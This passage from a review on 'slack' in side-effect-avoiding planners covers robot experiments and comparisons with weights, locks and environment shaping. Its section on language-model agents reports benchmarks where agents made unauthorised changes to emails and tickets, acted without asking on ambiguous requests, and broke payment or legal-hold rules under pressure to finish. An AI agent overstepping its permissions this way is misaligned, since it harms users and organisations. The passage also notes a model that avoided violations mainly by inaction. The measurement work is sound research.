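The robot has to compare all the routes rather than apply the rule one route at a time and stop at the first poor return. Suppose that the partial detour still left a penalty of 18. Its two extra steps would remove only one point each, so with k = 3 a robot that considered no further routes would cross the rug. Yet the full detour removes 20 points for five extra steps, or four per step, which meets the threshold. If the robot may choose at random, it can avoid this problem by mixing the direct route with the full detour, so that even a small amount of slack removes an average of four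 points per extra step.

### Choosing from a menu

Users may find it easier to choose between results than to pick a number for the slack. Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest, as future work, that the algorithm could present solutions for several values of slack and let the user pick one. In the room example, the user would choose among the three routes.

The calculated slack would be useful here as the largest value on the menu, since slack beyond 5 doesn't improve the result. Choosing the spacing takes more care. Steps of one would give six values of slack but only three different routes, while offering only 0 and 5 would leave out the partial detour, which many owners might like best. In other problems the result changes less abruptly. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for instance, reports a fairly gradual effect in one simulation as slack increases from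 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

With one task and one kind of side effect, the options form a single list, from the fastest to the one with the smallest side effect. If noise, fuel and wear also matter, there can be far too many combinations to list. Miura and colleagues note this problem with methods that compute every policy on the *Pareto front*, which is the set of policies that can't improve on one objective without doing worse on another. That set can be so large that it may be hard to present.

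### Learning the limit from choices

Another way to keep the menu manageable is to show two options at a time and learn from the user's choices. *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (Wilde, Blidaru et al., 2019) does this for robots that carry materials around an industrial facility. Users first draw traffic rules on a map, such as one-way roads, zones with a lower speed limit and areas to avoid. The system plans a path that obeys all the rules, then asks the user to choose between it and a faster path that breaks some of them. The chosen path becomes the current one, which the robot can already use, and the system may later compare it with another alternative.

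Each rule has a hidden weight, the time saving for which the user would accept a violation. The system infers limits on this weight from the paths the user accepts or refuses, without asking for the weight directly. If a user accepts a path that saves 20 seconds by cutting through an avoidance area, keeping out of that area is worth at most 20 seconds to that user, and if the user refuses, it is worth at least 20.

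In a user study, nearly all participants accepted some of the alternatives. The robot's performance improved by 14 per cent on average, after no more than 20 choices per person. It improved most for the users whose rules had slowed the robot most. Wilde and colleagues suggest that people may not realise how much their rules slow the robot until they see the paths, which is a reason to doubt limits that users set in advance. The size of the improvement is weaker evidence, because the system started from the strictest path and offered faster ones, so nearly any change that a user accepted would speed up the robot.

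The same approach would work for the rug. An owner who prefers the full detour to the direct route accepts five extra steps to remove 20 points, so k is at most 4. If the owner also prefers the partial detour to the full one, removing 5 more points isn't worth three more steps, so k is at least 1.7. After these two choices, the robot can apply this range to a room it has never seen. It should take a detour that removes 5 points per step and skip one that removes 1 point per step. For a detour that removes between 1.7 and 4 points per step, it would have to ask again.

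This yields an exchange rate between steps and dirt, so it leads back to the weighted sum, but the owner never has to state the rate. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) defends this approach by arguing that users find weights hard to express and judge a robot by what it does. It therefore measures success by how good the learned path is for the user, rather than by how close the learned weights are to the true ones. In the three-route room, guessing k = 2 when the true value is 7 would be a large error, but it would leave the owner no worse off.

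Users are not perfectly consistent, and a single careless answer could rule out the correct value. *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (2019) therefore treats each answer as evidence that shifts probabilities.

*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) presents a method closer to slack itself. The method assumes that people rank their objectives and turn to a lower one only when two options are about equally good on the higher one. It uses a record of a person's choices to learn the objectives, their ranking and, for each objective, a threshold ε for how large a difference has to be before it counts. In the model, a person is more likely than not to regard one option as significantly better only if it leads by more than ε. The two example applications are inspired by cancer treatment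 and organ transplantation.

For someone who ranks time above dirt, ε and slack can lead to different decisions, even though ε looks like slack that the system has learned from choices. If the owner's threshold is four steps and we ignore the randomness in the model, the owner prefers the partial detour to the direct route, because it is cleaner and the two-step difference doesn't count. The owner also prefers the full detour to the partial one, because it is cleaner still and only three steps longer. But the direct route beats the full detour, because a five-step difference does count. These preferences form a cycle, so no route is best. A planner with a slack of 4 avoids the cycle because it compares every route with the fastest one. Its limit is 14 steps, so it takes the partial detour.

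## What has slack cost and gained in tests?

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested slack on two simulated tasks, pushing a box and driving past puddles. They published their first results in 2020 and a fuller account in 2022. Each task has five versions, all on 15 by 15 grids. In the box task, every action takes one unit of time, and pushing the box brings a penalty of 10, 5 or 0, depending on which of three kinds of surface it crosses. The versions differ in where the box starts and where the sensitive surfaces lie. The driving task follows the rules described earlier, with the same penalties of 10 and 5 for splashing.

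The system starts with no information about the penalties, so the tests cover learning as well as planning. It is compared with two systems at opposite extremes. One is given every penalty at the start and avoids all harmful actions, or picks the least harmful if it has no choice. The other learns nothing and takes the fastest route. The published values are averages over 100 trials.

### How the system learned what does damage

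Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several ways of telling the system about penalties. They used an "oracle", a source that always answers correctly, in place of the human.

| Method | What the system receives | Result when the side effect was avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | The exact penalty for a randomly chosen action in a randomly chosen state | Large reduction in penalties after 500 queries |
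| Strict approval | A yes or no for such an action, with a no for any side effect | Large reduction after 500 queries |
| Lenient approval | The same, but with a no only for severe side effects | Weaker, because mild side effects stayed unknown |
| Corrections | A better action whenever the observer stops the system | Good results from few samples |
| Demonstrations | Complete runs from start to goal | Unreliable even with more runs, but better than no learning |
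| Exploration | Penalties for the system's own trial moves in a simulator | Good results after a moderate number of runs |

Only random queries and exploration give the system actual penalties. The other methods separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, and the system then assigns every unacceptable action the highest penalty in the problem. Under strict approval, the system treats a mild stain as being as bad as a severe one. This does no harm when a clean route exists, because the robot avoids both. But Saisubramanian and colleagues also built box problems in which every path to the goal crosses a sensitive surface, so the robot has to choose the lesser damage. Strict approval performed worse there because it couldn't tell mild damage from severe. Demonstrations did as well as the other methods on these problems.

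The tests of these unavoidable cases used the 15 per cent slack discussed above. The two papers differ on whether driving is one of these cases. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* mentions similar results for driving, while the 2022 paper leaves driving out because the vehicle can always slow down, which makes every splash avoidable. The later account makes more sense given the rules of the task.

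Demonstrations give the system limited information. It compares a person's run with its own plan, and wherever the two differ, it assumes that its own action was harmful. It learns nothing about places the person never went. The person may also demonstrate a route that the slack doesn't allow. If someone shows the full detour to a robot with a slack of 2, the robot learns that the direct route is bad but can't take the detour.

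A *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicts penalties from this feedback. In the box task, its inputs are whether the robot is pushing the box and what surface it is on, which gives six combinations. In the driving task, they are the speed, whether there is a puddle and whether a pedestrian is near, which gives eight. The system therefore had very little to learn once the feedback had covered each combination.

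Random queries spread over the whole driving grid, while exploration mostly stayed around the fastest route. Choosing a random move nine times in ten instead of one time in ten made little difference. The narrow coverage was often enough because the states near the fastest route matter most for finishing the task.

Slack covers only the time the robot loses, not the effort people put into giving it feedback. Corrections need few samples, but someone has to watch the robot constantly. Random queries require a person to put an exact number on a single move out of context, and the tests allowed up to 7,000 of them. A household would probably rather have the robot take five extra steps than answer 7,000 questions.

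### Varying the slack

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the effect of slack on the problems with avoidable side effects by setting it at 40 to 100 per cent of the calculated value. The system had first learned from 7,000 queries or 100 exploration runs. As the slack rose, the average penalty tended to fall, while the average task cost barely changed. The researchers conclude that the calculated slack is reasonable and affects the task "only by a small margin".

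The low cost is unsurprising, because the calculated slack was mostly within 15 per cent of the task's cost. A planner that respected the limit could lose at most about 6 per cent at the lowest setting and 15 per cent at the highest. The drop in penalties is more informative, since nothing guaranteed that the learned penalties would be good enough for the planner to use the extra time well. For some forms of feedback, they apparently weren't. The 2020 paper notes that certain methods did no better with more slack, and treats this as a limitation of those methods.

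The same test could give quite different results on other maps. In the invented three-route room, slack at 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of the calculated value would be 2, 3, 4 and 5 steps. The robot would take 12 steps at the first three settings and 15 at the last, which is 20 to 50 per cent more than with no slack. The penalty would stay at 5 until the last setting, then drop to 0. The published tests also included runs without slack, but no settings between zero and 40 per cent. In the invented room, the first two steps of slack are the most valuable, and they fall in that gap.

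These experiments show that a system can learn from feedback and use what it learns to make a less harmful plan. They are much weaker evidence of how large the benefit would be elsewhere. Repeating a trial 100 times averages out chance in the learning and in the robot's moves, but there were only ten maps, and the researchers chose where to put the rugs and puddles. The researchers also gave the system the features that predict the damage, such as the surface type, and it did worse without them.

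### A household robot with three objectives

In the tests above, the task came first and the system used its slack to avoid damage. Wray, Tiomkin and colleagues (2022) tried several other rankings in *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints*, using a robot with three objectives. The robot should reach a goal quickly, and it loses a point for each step on the way. It should also stay out of one region, where it loses a point for each step, and monitor another, where it gains a point for each step.

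The robot has no model of what its actions lead to, so it can't work out the best action in advance as the planners described earlier do. Instead it learns by a *policy gradient* method. A neural network chooses actions, the robot tries them out, and training adjusts the network to raise the expected reward. To enforce the slack, training subtracts points whenever an action sets back a higher-ranked objective by more than the limit for a single step. Actions within the limit aren't penalized, so the robot has no reason to be more careful than the limit requires.

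Wray and colleagues ran simulations with four arrangements of the objectives, training the network for 300,000 iterations on each. When the goal ranked first, more slack on it improved both avoidance and monitoring. When avoidance and monitoring ranked above the goal, more slack made both worse and let the robot reach the goal faster. Slack allows worse performance on a higher-ranked objective in order to improve a lower-ranked one, so the ranking determines whether it makes a robot more or less careful.

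The researchers then tested a real robot in a home, ranking monitoring first, avoidance second and reaching the goal last. With no slack, the robot put monitoring first and incurred penalties for entering the region it was supposed to avoid. With a slack of 100 on monitoring, it stayed out of that region on its way to the goal.

A slack of 100 is very generous because the limit applies to each step, and the robot can gain or lose at most one point for monitoring per step. With a discount factor of 0.95, as in the box tests, its total future score would be between −20 and +20, so no single choice could lower it by more than 40. A limit of 100 would then rule out nothing, and the second robot would be free to ignore monitoring altogether. The run compares two paths in one home, with no slack setting in between, so it doesn't show how much monitoring a robot with moderate slack would give up.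 Wray and colleagues describe their paper as primarily theoretical, and the robot demonstrates that the method runs on hardware.

### Robots that do damage together

In *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (2024), Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues simulated robots that push boxes in neighbouring areas. One robot on a noisy stretch of floor brings no penalty, but several at the same time make enough noise to bring a penalty of 10. In a second simulation, robots paint walls and block a narrow corridor if more than one enters it. The penalty is 5, or 10 if a person is nearby. The assigned task has first priority in both simulations, and each robot has its own slack.

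The robots use *Q-learning*, which estimates by trial and error how good each action is in each state. Choudhury and colleagues compared three versions. In the coordinated version, each robot first discards the actions that would reduce its performance on its own task too much, and neighbouring robots then choose together from the remaining actions. In the second version, the robots don't communicate, and each takes an equal share of the joint penalty. In the third, each robot learns alone from a separate penalty. The researchers had to assume that this separate penalty was given. It would be hard to obtain in practice because the noise depends on what the other robots are doing.

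With six robots pushing boxes, the coordinated version removed about 60 per cent of the side effects and kept at least 90 per cent of the task's original value. Without communication, the robots removed about 50 per cent of the side effects and used more slack. A further test allowed every robot its full slack and varied the number of robots. The table shows the average percentage of that slack they used.

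| Robots | Coordinated | No communication | Separate penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 9.5 | 3.7 |
| 7 | 35.9 | 45.7 | 26.4 |

The largest reduction in side effects, 90 per cent, came with seven robots, but they also used by far the largest share of their slack, about fourteen times the share used by the team of six. The set-up suggests that full slack means the whole value of a robot's task. If so, the seven robots gave up more than a third of that value. Choudhury and colleagues conclude that coordination reduces side effects "without using much slack", which fits the smaller teams but hardly this one. The seven robots also worked on larger areas, 7 by 7 cells each instead of 5 by 5, so it is unclear whether the extra robot or the extra space increased the use of slack.

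Averages also don't show how unevenly the robots use their slack. Among the four robots that didn't communicate, one used 21.6 per cent of its slack while another used 0.5 per cent. With coordination, the range was 0.5 to 7.1 per cent. If each robot works for a different person, one person's robot may do most of the waiting even when the average is low.

These experiments also test in practice the per-step rule from 2015, which Choudhury and colleagues used to limit single actions. In the painting task, the coordinated version tended to beat the one without communication only when the granted slack exceeded 40 per cent of the task's value. Yet the robots lost less than 5 per cent, so the granted slack overstated the loss at least eightfold. The researchers attribute the gap between slack granted and slack used in the box task to the same conservative rule.

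In the painting task, robots that learned from human feedback avoided about half of the side effects. Choudhury and colleagues assumed that the feedback contained no mistakes. The robots learned in a simulator over 2,000 episodes, and the results come from five randomly generated problems, each with five separate rounds of planning and 200 test runs.

### Keeping clear of obstacles first

Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality*, rank safety above path length. The first objective is to make the path's smallest distance from any obstacle as large as possible, and the second is to keep the path short. Their simulated vehicles have momentum or a limited steering angle, so they can't turn on the spot as a robot on a grid can. The planner samples random controls and builds a tree of possible movements until some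 of them reach the goal.

Two paths through continuous space almost never have exactly the same clearance, so a planner that strictly ranked clearance above length would almost never compare their lengths. This problem rarely arises on a grid. Razzaq and colleagues solve it with slack, treating all paths within a tolerance ε of the best clearance as equal and choosing the shortest. This is the total limit described earlier, applied to path clearance.

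In the first test, many paths through a wide passage had the same maximum clearance. A standard planner that considered only clearance found such paths reliably, but their lengths varied widely over 100 ten-second runs. The planner with a tolerance reached the best clearance about as quickly, and its paths clustered near the shortest possible length. It gave up almost no clearance to shorten them, because one path was best for both clearance and length and the tolerance only had to make up for the planner's imprecision.

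In the second test, the objectives conflicted, because an upper corridor had slightly more clearance but a lower one was shorter. With 30 seconds per run, the planner consistently chose the upper corridor and stayed within its tolerance. The standard planner with a small weight on length either produced widely varying lengths or drifted to the lower corridor, depending on the weight. If the user set the tolerance above the difference in clearance, the planner would choose the lower corridor instead, since the two would count as equally safe and the lower one is shorter.

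In the rug example, too much slack makes the robot slow, but here it brings the vehicle close to a wall, because the vehicle gives up distance from obstacles to save time. If the vehicle must always stay a certain distance from obstacles, a fixed minimum is safer than an allowance measured from the best achievable clearance, which may itself be poor. Razzaq and colleagues also tested a planner with a fixed minimum clearance of 9 units.

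Their guarantees for the tolerance hold only when there are two objectives. With three, more slack on the first can tighten the limit on the second, as in the race-track tests described earlier. Razzaq and colleagues show that the result on the last objective can then be arbitrarily bad.

### Language-model agents that use software

A language-model agent, which carries out tasks by operating software, can also cause damage while completing its task. An agent asked to answer a customer's email might add an unrequested comment to an internal ticket about the same problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents a benchmark of 201 tasks involving emails, calendars and tickets. The benchmark scores completion and unauthorised changes separately. For each task, the researchers list the changes the user has permitted, and a program compares them with the changes the agent made.

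Eleven models each attempted every task once. They reached the goal in 89.2 per cent of the runs and made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent. Of the runs that reached the goal, 12.8 per cent included such a change, so a test that checked only for completion would have counted them as successes. Most of these involved ambiguous requests, such as a request to forward an email when two emails fit the user's description. The instructions told the agent to ask in such cases, but in 38.8 per cent of them it changed something without asking. On the other tasks, 4.1 per cent of successful runs included unauthorised changes.

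Checking whether careful models complete less doesn't measure how much caution reduces performance, as a few rows from the benchmark's results show.

| Model | Goal reached (%) | Unauthorised changes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5 | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6 | 23.9 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 85.6 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6 | 5.5 |

Across all eleven models, the percentages for goals reached and damage done have almost no correlation (about 0.07). Gemini 3.1 Pro did the least damage and reached fewer goals than most, but MiniMax M2.5 reached exactly as many goals and did more than three times as much damage. The models differ in skill as well as caution, and a skilled one can reach more goals while doing less damage.

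The benchmark also doesn't penalize an agent for being cautious by asking a question, although a real user would have to read it and reply. Ambiguous tasks have no goal to reach, so the program counts the goal as reached whatever the agent does. (Without these tasks, the completion rate would be about 86 per cent.) Slack for an office assistant might well consist of a number of interruptions per day, which the benchmark doesn't count.

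In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) designed tasks that an agent can nearly, but not fully, complete without breaking a rule. In one kind of task, an agent has to make payments, but the finance procedure requires two signatures and one payment has only one. The agent can leave that payment out and report back, or break the rule and finish. The 97 scenarios are set in seven invented organisations, and nobody is available to grant permission.

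Twelve open models attempted the tasks with and without pressure to finish. Under pressure, the agent had instructions not to stop until the work was "fully done", and a program sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. The researchers also varied where the rule appeared. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent broke the rule.

| Where the agent finds the rule | Without pressure | With pressure |
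|---|---|---|
| In an internal document | 32.2 | 43.6 |
| In the user's request | 4.7 | 8.5 |

Telling an agent that only completion is acceptable is close to giving it zero slack. If it took the instruction literally, it would have to break the rule. Most runs still didn't break the rule, so the models evidently didn't take the instruction literally. But pressure raised violations in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and rule position, and half of the added violations occurred before the program first sent the agent back.

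When agents under pressure broke a rule from a document, the rule had appeared on their screen before they first used a work tool in 98.3 per cent of cases. Another language model examined a sample of these cases and found that the agent had written the rule down before acting in 89 per cent of them. Unlike the box-pushing robot, these agents usually had the information but gave priority to the user's goal. More slack could help them, since it would make an unfinished job acceptable, but many of the rules protect things such as patients' consent or records under a legal hold, which should rank above the task anyway.

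Lee and colleagues also found that the median number of tool calls per run rose from 22 without pressure to 41 with it. So in these tasks the cautious choice, stopping, takes fewer steps but leaves the user's work unfinished. Part of the increase probably comes from agents that kept to the rule and had to go back to a job they could not properly finish.

Neither benchmark sets an explicit slack budget. Lee and colleagues keep the necessary shortfall small, but they don't tell the agent how much it may leave undone or vary that amount. Their program checks only whether the agent fully met the goal. To test slack, researchers would give the same model the same tasks with different allowances, such as zero, one or three unpaid invoices out of forty, and record the damage at each level.

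A gap in completion can't replace such a test, because an agent may complete fewer tasks for reasons unrelated to caution. One of the twelve models, gpt-oss-20b, often used no work tools at all. It also acted least often in a version of the tasks with no rule against acting, so its clean record is partly due to inactivity. Similarly, someone who sees the robot in the three-route room arrive after 12 steps can't tell whether its slack was 2, 3 or 4, or whether it had no slack and took a wrong turn.

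## How does slack compare with weights, hard limits and changing the surroundings?

Instead of granting the robot slack, the rug's owner could tell it how many extra steps avoiding a stain is worth, forbid it to dirty the rug, limit the amount of dirt, or put a sheet over the rug. The table shows what the owner must supply for each method and what the method guarantees if the planner has correct information and finds an exact solution.

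| Method | What the user specifies | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Slack | Largest acceptable loss on the task | Task cost stays within the slack |
| Weighted sum | Exchange rate between task cost and damage | Lowest combined score, but no limit on either part |
| Locked features | Which things the system may change | Nothing changes without permission, but the task may not get done |
| Cap on side effects | Largest acceptable damage | Damage stays under the cap, but the task may take any amount of time |
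| Environment shaping | Possible changes and their costs, a tolerance for damage, and a slack | Task cost stays within the slack, and damage is no worse than before |

### Putting a price on damage

Dividing the weighted sum described earlier, penalty + k × steps, by k gives steps + β × penalty, where β = 1/k is the number of extra steps the owner would accept to remove one penalty point. With β = 0.2, the robot in the three-route room takes the partial detour.

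Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, designed a weighted sum that doesn't require anyone to list what counts as damage. At each step, the robot receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁),

where r is the reward for the task, sₜ₊₁ is the state the robot has brought about, and s′ₜ₊₁ is a *baseline* state, such as the one that would exist if the robot had done nothing. The deviation d measures how far the two are apart.

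*Relative reachability* measures deviation, d, as the average loss in the robot's ability to reach each possible state, compared with the baseline. Suppose a house has two rugs and 100 possible states, 25 for each combination of clean and dirty. The robot can get from any state to any other, except that it can't clean a rug. If it dirties one rug, it can no longer reach the 50 states in which that rug is clean, so d = 0.5. If it dirties the second rug too, only 25 states remain reachable and d rises to 0.75. A simpler measure, which checks only whether the robot can still get back to the baseline, would give 1 in both cases, so a robot that had dirtied one rug would have no reason to avoid dirtying the other.

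The choice of baseline also matters. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state, a robot in a simulated sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. When they used the state that would exist if the robot had never acted, a robot rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward and put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the robot. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step, and counting delayed effects, avoided both problems. But doing nothing can be disastrous. If a car did nothing on a winding road, it would crash and spill any coffee on board, so this comparison gives it no reason to avoid spilling coffee on the seats.

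With relative reachability, the user doesn't have to answer questions about rugs, but the method can penalise changes that the user would welcome. Krakovna (2018) also notes in *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the method, that people may care about effects that don't reduce future options. If the robot could clean the rug afterwards, a version that ignores how long cleaning takes would not count the dirt. The exact measure compares every pair of states, which is practical only on small grids.

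Someone still has to choose β. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure hidden from the robot, which represented what the designer really wanted. This is a fair way to compare penalties, but a household has no such measure and would have to watch the robot and adjust β until the behaviour looked right.

In their 2022 experiments, Saisubramanian and colleagues compared slack with an adapted version of this weighted sum. The system measured deviation with a model of the side effects learned from random queries. They tried β from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported results for 0.8, which gave the best trade-off in training. The weighted sum performed poorly however many queries the system had made. With a perfect model of the side effects, it did much better, and sometimes about as well as the system that knew every penalty from the start.

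The slack planner did well with penalties learned from the same kind of query, so the result favours slack when information is imperfect. However, Saisubramanian and colleagues say a direct comparison was not feasible because the original method relies on assumptions that don't hold in their setting.

The difference may arise because a weighted sum depends on the size of the penalties, while slack depends only on which allowed route has the lowest penalty. Suppose the robot in the three-route room learns penalties that are half their true size. With β = 0.2, the direct route totals 12 and the partial detour 12.5, so the robot crosses the rug. With a slack of 2, it still takes the partial detour, because that route's learned penalty is 2.5 and the direct route's is 10.

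A robot that uses a weighted sum can be very slow if it overestimates a penalty. At β = 0.2, a penalty of 20 justifies a detour of up to 4 steps, but if the robot mistakenly learns a penalty of 2,000, it will go up to 400 steps out of its way. Slack limits the detour however large the learned penalty is, which is a drawback if the penalty really is 2,000.

### A route that no weight selects

Suppose the partial detour takes 14 steps instead of 12 and leaves a penalty of 8 instead of 5, while the other two routes stay the same. The last three columns give steps + β × penalty.

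| Route | Steps | Penalty | β = 0.1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 20 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
| Partial detour | 14 | 8 | 14.8 | 16 | 18 |
| Full detour | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

No value of β gives the partial detour the lowest total. It beats the direct route only if β is above 1/3, because it adds 4 steps and removes 12 penalty points. It beats the full detour only if β is below 1/8, because it saves 1 step and adds 8 points. A slack of 4 selects the partial detour, because it sets the limit at 14 steps and the lowest penalty within that limit is 8.

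A defender of weights can reply that the partial detour is a poor option. If the robot randomly took the direct route 20 per cent of the time and the full detour 80 per cent, it would also average 14 steps, but its expected penalty would be 4 instead of 8. The two routes tie at β = 0.25, so this mixture is among the best policies for that weight. However, the weight alone doesn't determine the proportions, because every mixture of the two routes has the same total.

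The reply is correct about averages. A slack planner that can randomise would choose the same mixture, so slack has an advantage here only if the robot must follow a fixed route. One reason to require a fixed route is that some damage is permanent and can't be averaged over trips. If the first crossing ruins the rug for good, the mixture has a 67 per cent chance of ruining it within five trips, for an expected loss of about 13 points. The partial detour would ruin one corner on the first trip and do no further harm, for a loss of 8 points.

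### Locking things against change

An owner who can't say how large the penalty for dirtying a rug should be may still be able to say whether the robot is allowed to dirty it. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), built a planner that uses such permissions. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch in a building with a carpet, boxes and doors. The planner sorts these features into those the robot may change, those it must not change (*locked* features) and those it has no instructions about. It treats the unknown features as locked until the user gives permission to change them.

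The planner then finds the best way to do the task without changing any locked feature. It can use the same kind of linear program as for the total slack limit, with the added constraint that the robot's expected time is zero in any state where a locked feature has changed. In the three-route room, this rules out both routes that touch the rug, so the robot takes the full detour.

The guarantee holds only if the robot can predict what its actions will change. Zhang and colleagues assume it has a complete model and lacks only knowledge of the user's wishes. The box-pushing robot has no such model. A single permission for the whole rug is also too coarse. If the owner allows some dirt on one corner and the robot records this as permission to dirty the rug, it takes the direct route. Zhang and colleagues mention finer permissions, such as moving a box only a short distance, but set them aside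 for simplicity.

Asking about every object in a building would exhaust the user, so the planner first works out which questions could matter. It starts by assuming that everything is permitted. The quickest route crosses the carpet, so the planner adds the carpet to its list of questions. It then plans again with the carpet off limits. The new route involves moving a box and opening a door, so it adds those too. It repeats this until no new features appear. In the example, another box and another door never make the list, because the best route would not change them whatever the user answered.

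If the robot may interrupt the user only once, it picks the question with the smallest *maximum regret*, which is the most it could lose by not having asked something else. Suppose that one route crosses a rug and takes 10 steps, another goes through a closed door and takes 13, and a third changes nothing and takes 15. If the robot asks only about the rug, the worst case is that the owner refuses but would have let it open the door. The robot then takes 15 steps instead of 13, a regret of 2. If it asks only about the door, the worst case is that the owner refuses but would have let it cross the rug. It then takes 15 steps instead of 10, a regret of 5, so it should ask about the rug.

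Sometimes every route changes something that the user hasn't approved. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), the robot asks the user one question at a time until it finds a permitted route or proves that none exists. If none exists, it stops and tells the user that it can't do the task safely. The planner tries to ask as few questions as possible, using an estimate of how likely the user is to permit each change.

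Starting with the most promising route doesn't always minimise the number of questions a robot has to ask. In one example from the paper, both routes to the goal change the same feature, and each also changes a feature that the other doesn't. The chance of permission is 50 per cent for the shared feature and 60 per cent for each of the others. A robot that starts with the most promising route asks about one of the 60 per cent features first and needs 2.24 questions on average. Asking about the shared feature first lowers the average to 1.7, because a refusal rules out both routes.

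Stopping makes sense when the harm is unacceptable, but it can be excessive when the harm is milder. In their survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues describe these methods as unsuitable when the system should reduce unavoidable side effects while still completing its task. If rugs cover the whole floor and the owner has locked them, the robot can't deliver the box. A robot with slack would deliver it over whichever rugs carry the lowest penalty. Krakovna and colleagues object more generally to fixed prohibitions on irreversible change, and give the example of a robot that has to make an omelette. A rule against breaking anything would stop it from breaking eggs, however much the user wanted the omelette. The planner that asks questions avoids this problem if the user gives it permission to break the eggs.

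### Limiting the damage first

The user can also reverse the order of priority by capping the side effects and having the planner do the task as well as possible under the cap. Zhang and colleagues note that their linear program allows this if the planner limits the expected time in unsafe states instead of setting it to zero. This is useful when the robot's moves can slip, because the planner may then be unable to rule out contact with the rug. Like slack on the total loss, such a limit applies only to the average.

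In a room that never changes, a cap and a slack can produce the same behavior. With the original three routes, a cap of 5 penalty points and a slack of 2 steps both lead to the partial detour. But suppose someone moves the furniture so that the partial detour takes 40 steps and the full detour 60, while the direct route still takes 10. The robot with the cap walks 40 steps and leaves the same small stain as before, but the robot with the slack takes the direct route across the rug. The user therefore has to decide whether to keep the delay or the damage predictable.

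A cap also needs a separate rule that the robot must finish, because standing still usually causes no side effects and so satisfies any cap. Zhang and colleagues therefore require the robot to reach its goal, but this requirement may conflict with the cap. If the rug covers the floor and the least harmful route has a penalty of 12, a cap of 5 leaves the planner with no solution.

Slack can also solve this problem if the user applies it to the damage instead of the task. The planner first finds the lowest penalty with which the robot can finish, here 12, and adds an allowance of, say, 3 points. It then looks for the fastest route with a penalty of at most 15. The obstacle tests described earlier used the same method. Its drawback in both cases is that even the lowest achievable penalty may be high.

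### Changing the room instead of the route

In all these methods, the robot has to know something about side effects or permissions before it can spare the rug. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021), the robot lacks this knowledge, and a person changes its surroundings instead. This person is called the *designer*, meaning of the environment, not the robot. In a home, the designer is normally the user. The designer has a list of possible changes, each with a cost, and a *tolerance*, which is the largest side-effect penalty the designer will accept.

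1. The robot plans for its task alone and gives the designer some sample runs.
2. The designer estimates the penalty of those runs. If it is within the tolerance, the process ends.
3. Otherwise, the designer chooses the change for which the penalty removed, minus the cost of the change, is largest. If no change is worth its cost, the process ends.
4. The robot plans again in the changed surroundings. If it can't finish its task within its slack, the designer undoes the change. The designer then goes back to the second step, without the change already tried.

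Here, slack instead limits how much the designer's changes may slow the robot down, compared with its best performance in the original surroundings. The robot never uses slack to avoid damage, because it doesn't know about any. If the designer blocks access to the rug in the three-route room, the robot has to take the full detour, so the change requires a slack of 5. Covering the rug with a sheet requires no slack, because the robot still takes the direct route. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein prove that a change can't affect the robot's plan if it alters only features the plan doesn't depend on.

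The method guarantees that the task stays within the slack and that the damage is no worse than at the start. It doesn't guarantee that the damage falls within the designer's tolerance, because the list may contain no suitable change, or only changes that cost more than they save. To subtract the cost of a sheet from the penalty for dirt, the designer must also put both on one scale, which means choosing the exchange rate that slack avoids.

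The first test used box pushing, with a penalty of 5 for dirtying a rug or knocking over a vase. The designer could choose from 24 changes, each with its own penalty for the designer. This was 0.4 per unit of area for removing a rug, 1 for moving the vase, and 0.2 per unit for other changes, such as laying a protective sheet. Both the robot's slack and the designer's tolerance were zero. After at most five sample runs, the designer could pick a change that avoided the side effect completely and left the robot's plan as it was. This also worked where the robot could not have avoided the damage by itself. Considering only three varied changes worked about as well as considering all 24.

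A program played the designer's part, and the researchers supplied a list with many changes that solve the problem, since all except blocking access left the robot's plan unaffected. The test therefore shows that the procedure finds a good change when one is on the list, but it provides little evidence about whether a person would think of one. The comparison with a robot that learns from approvals is also lopsided. Saisubramanian and colleagues reported in 2022 that this robot failed to reduce the damage, partly because avoiding it would have exceeded the slack. With zero slack, the robot had to ignore any feedback if following it would make its route longer.

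The second test involved cars and potholes, with a road authority as the designer. As in the puddle task, slowing down adds 1 to the cost of a move. Driving fast through a shallow pothole brings a penalty of 2 for the bumpy ride, and driving fast through a deep one brings 5 for possible damage to the car. The authority can fill a pothole for 2 units or lower the speed limit in a zone for 0.5 units per pothole there. Filling potholes doesn't slow the car, but it often isn't worth the money for a single car, since filling a shallow pothole costs as much as the penalty it removes. Lowering the speed limit is cheaper but uses up the car's slack.

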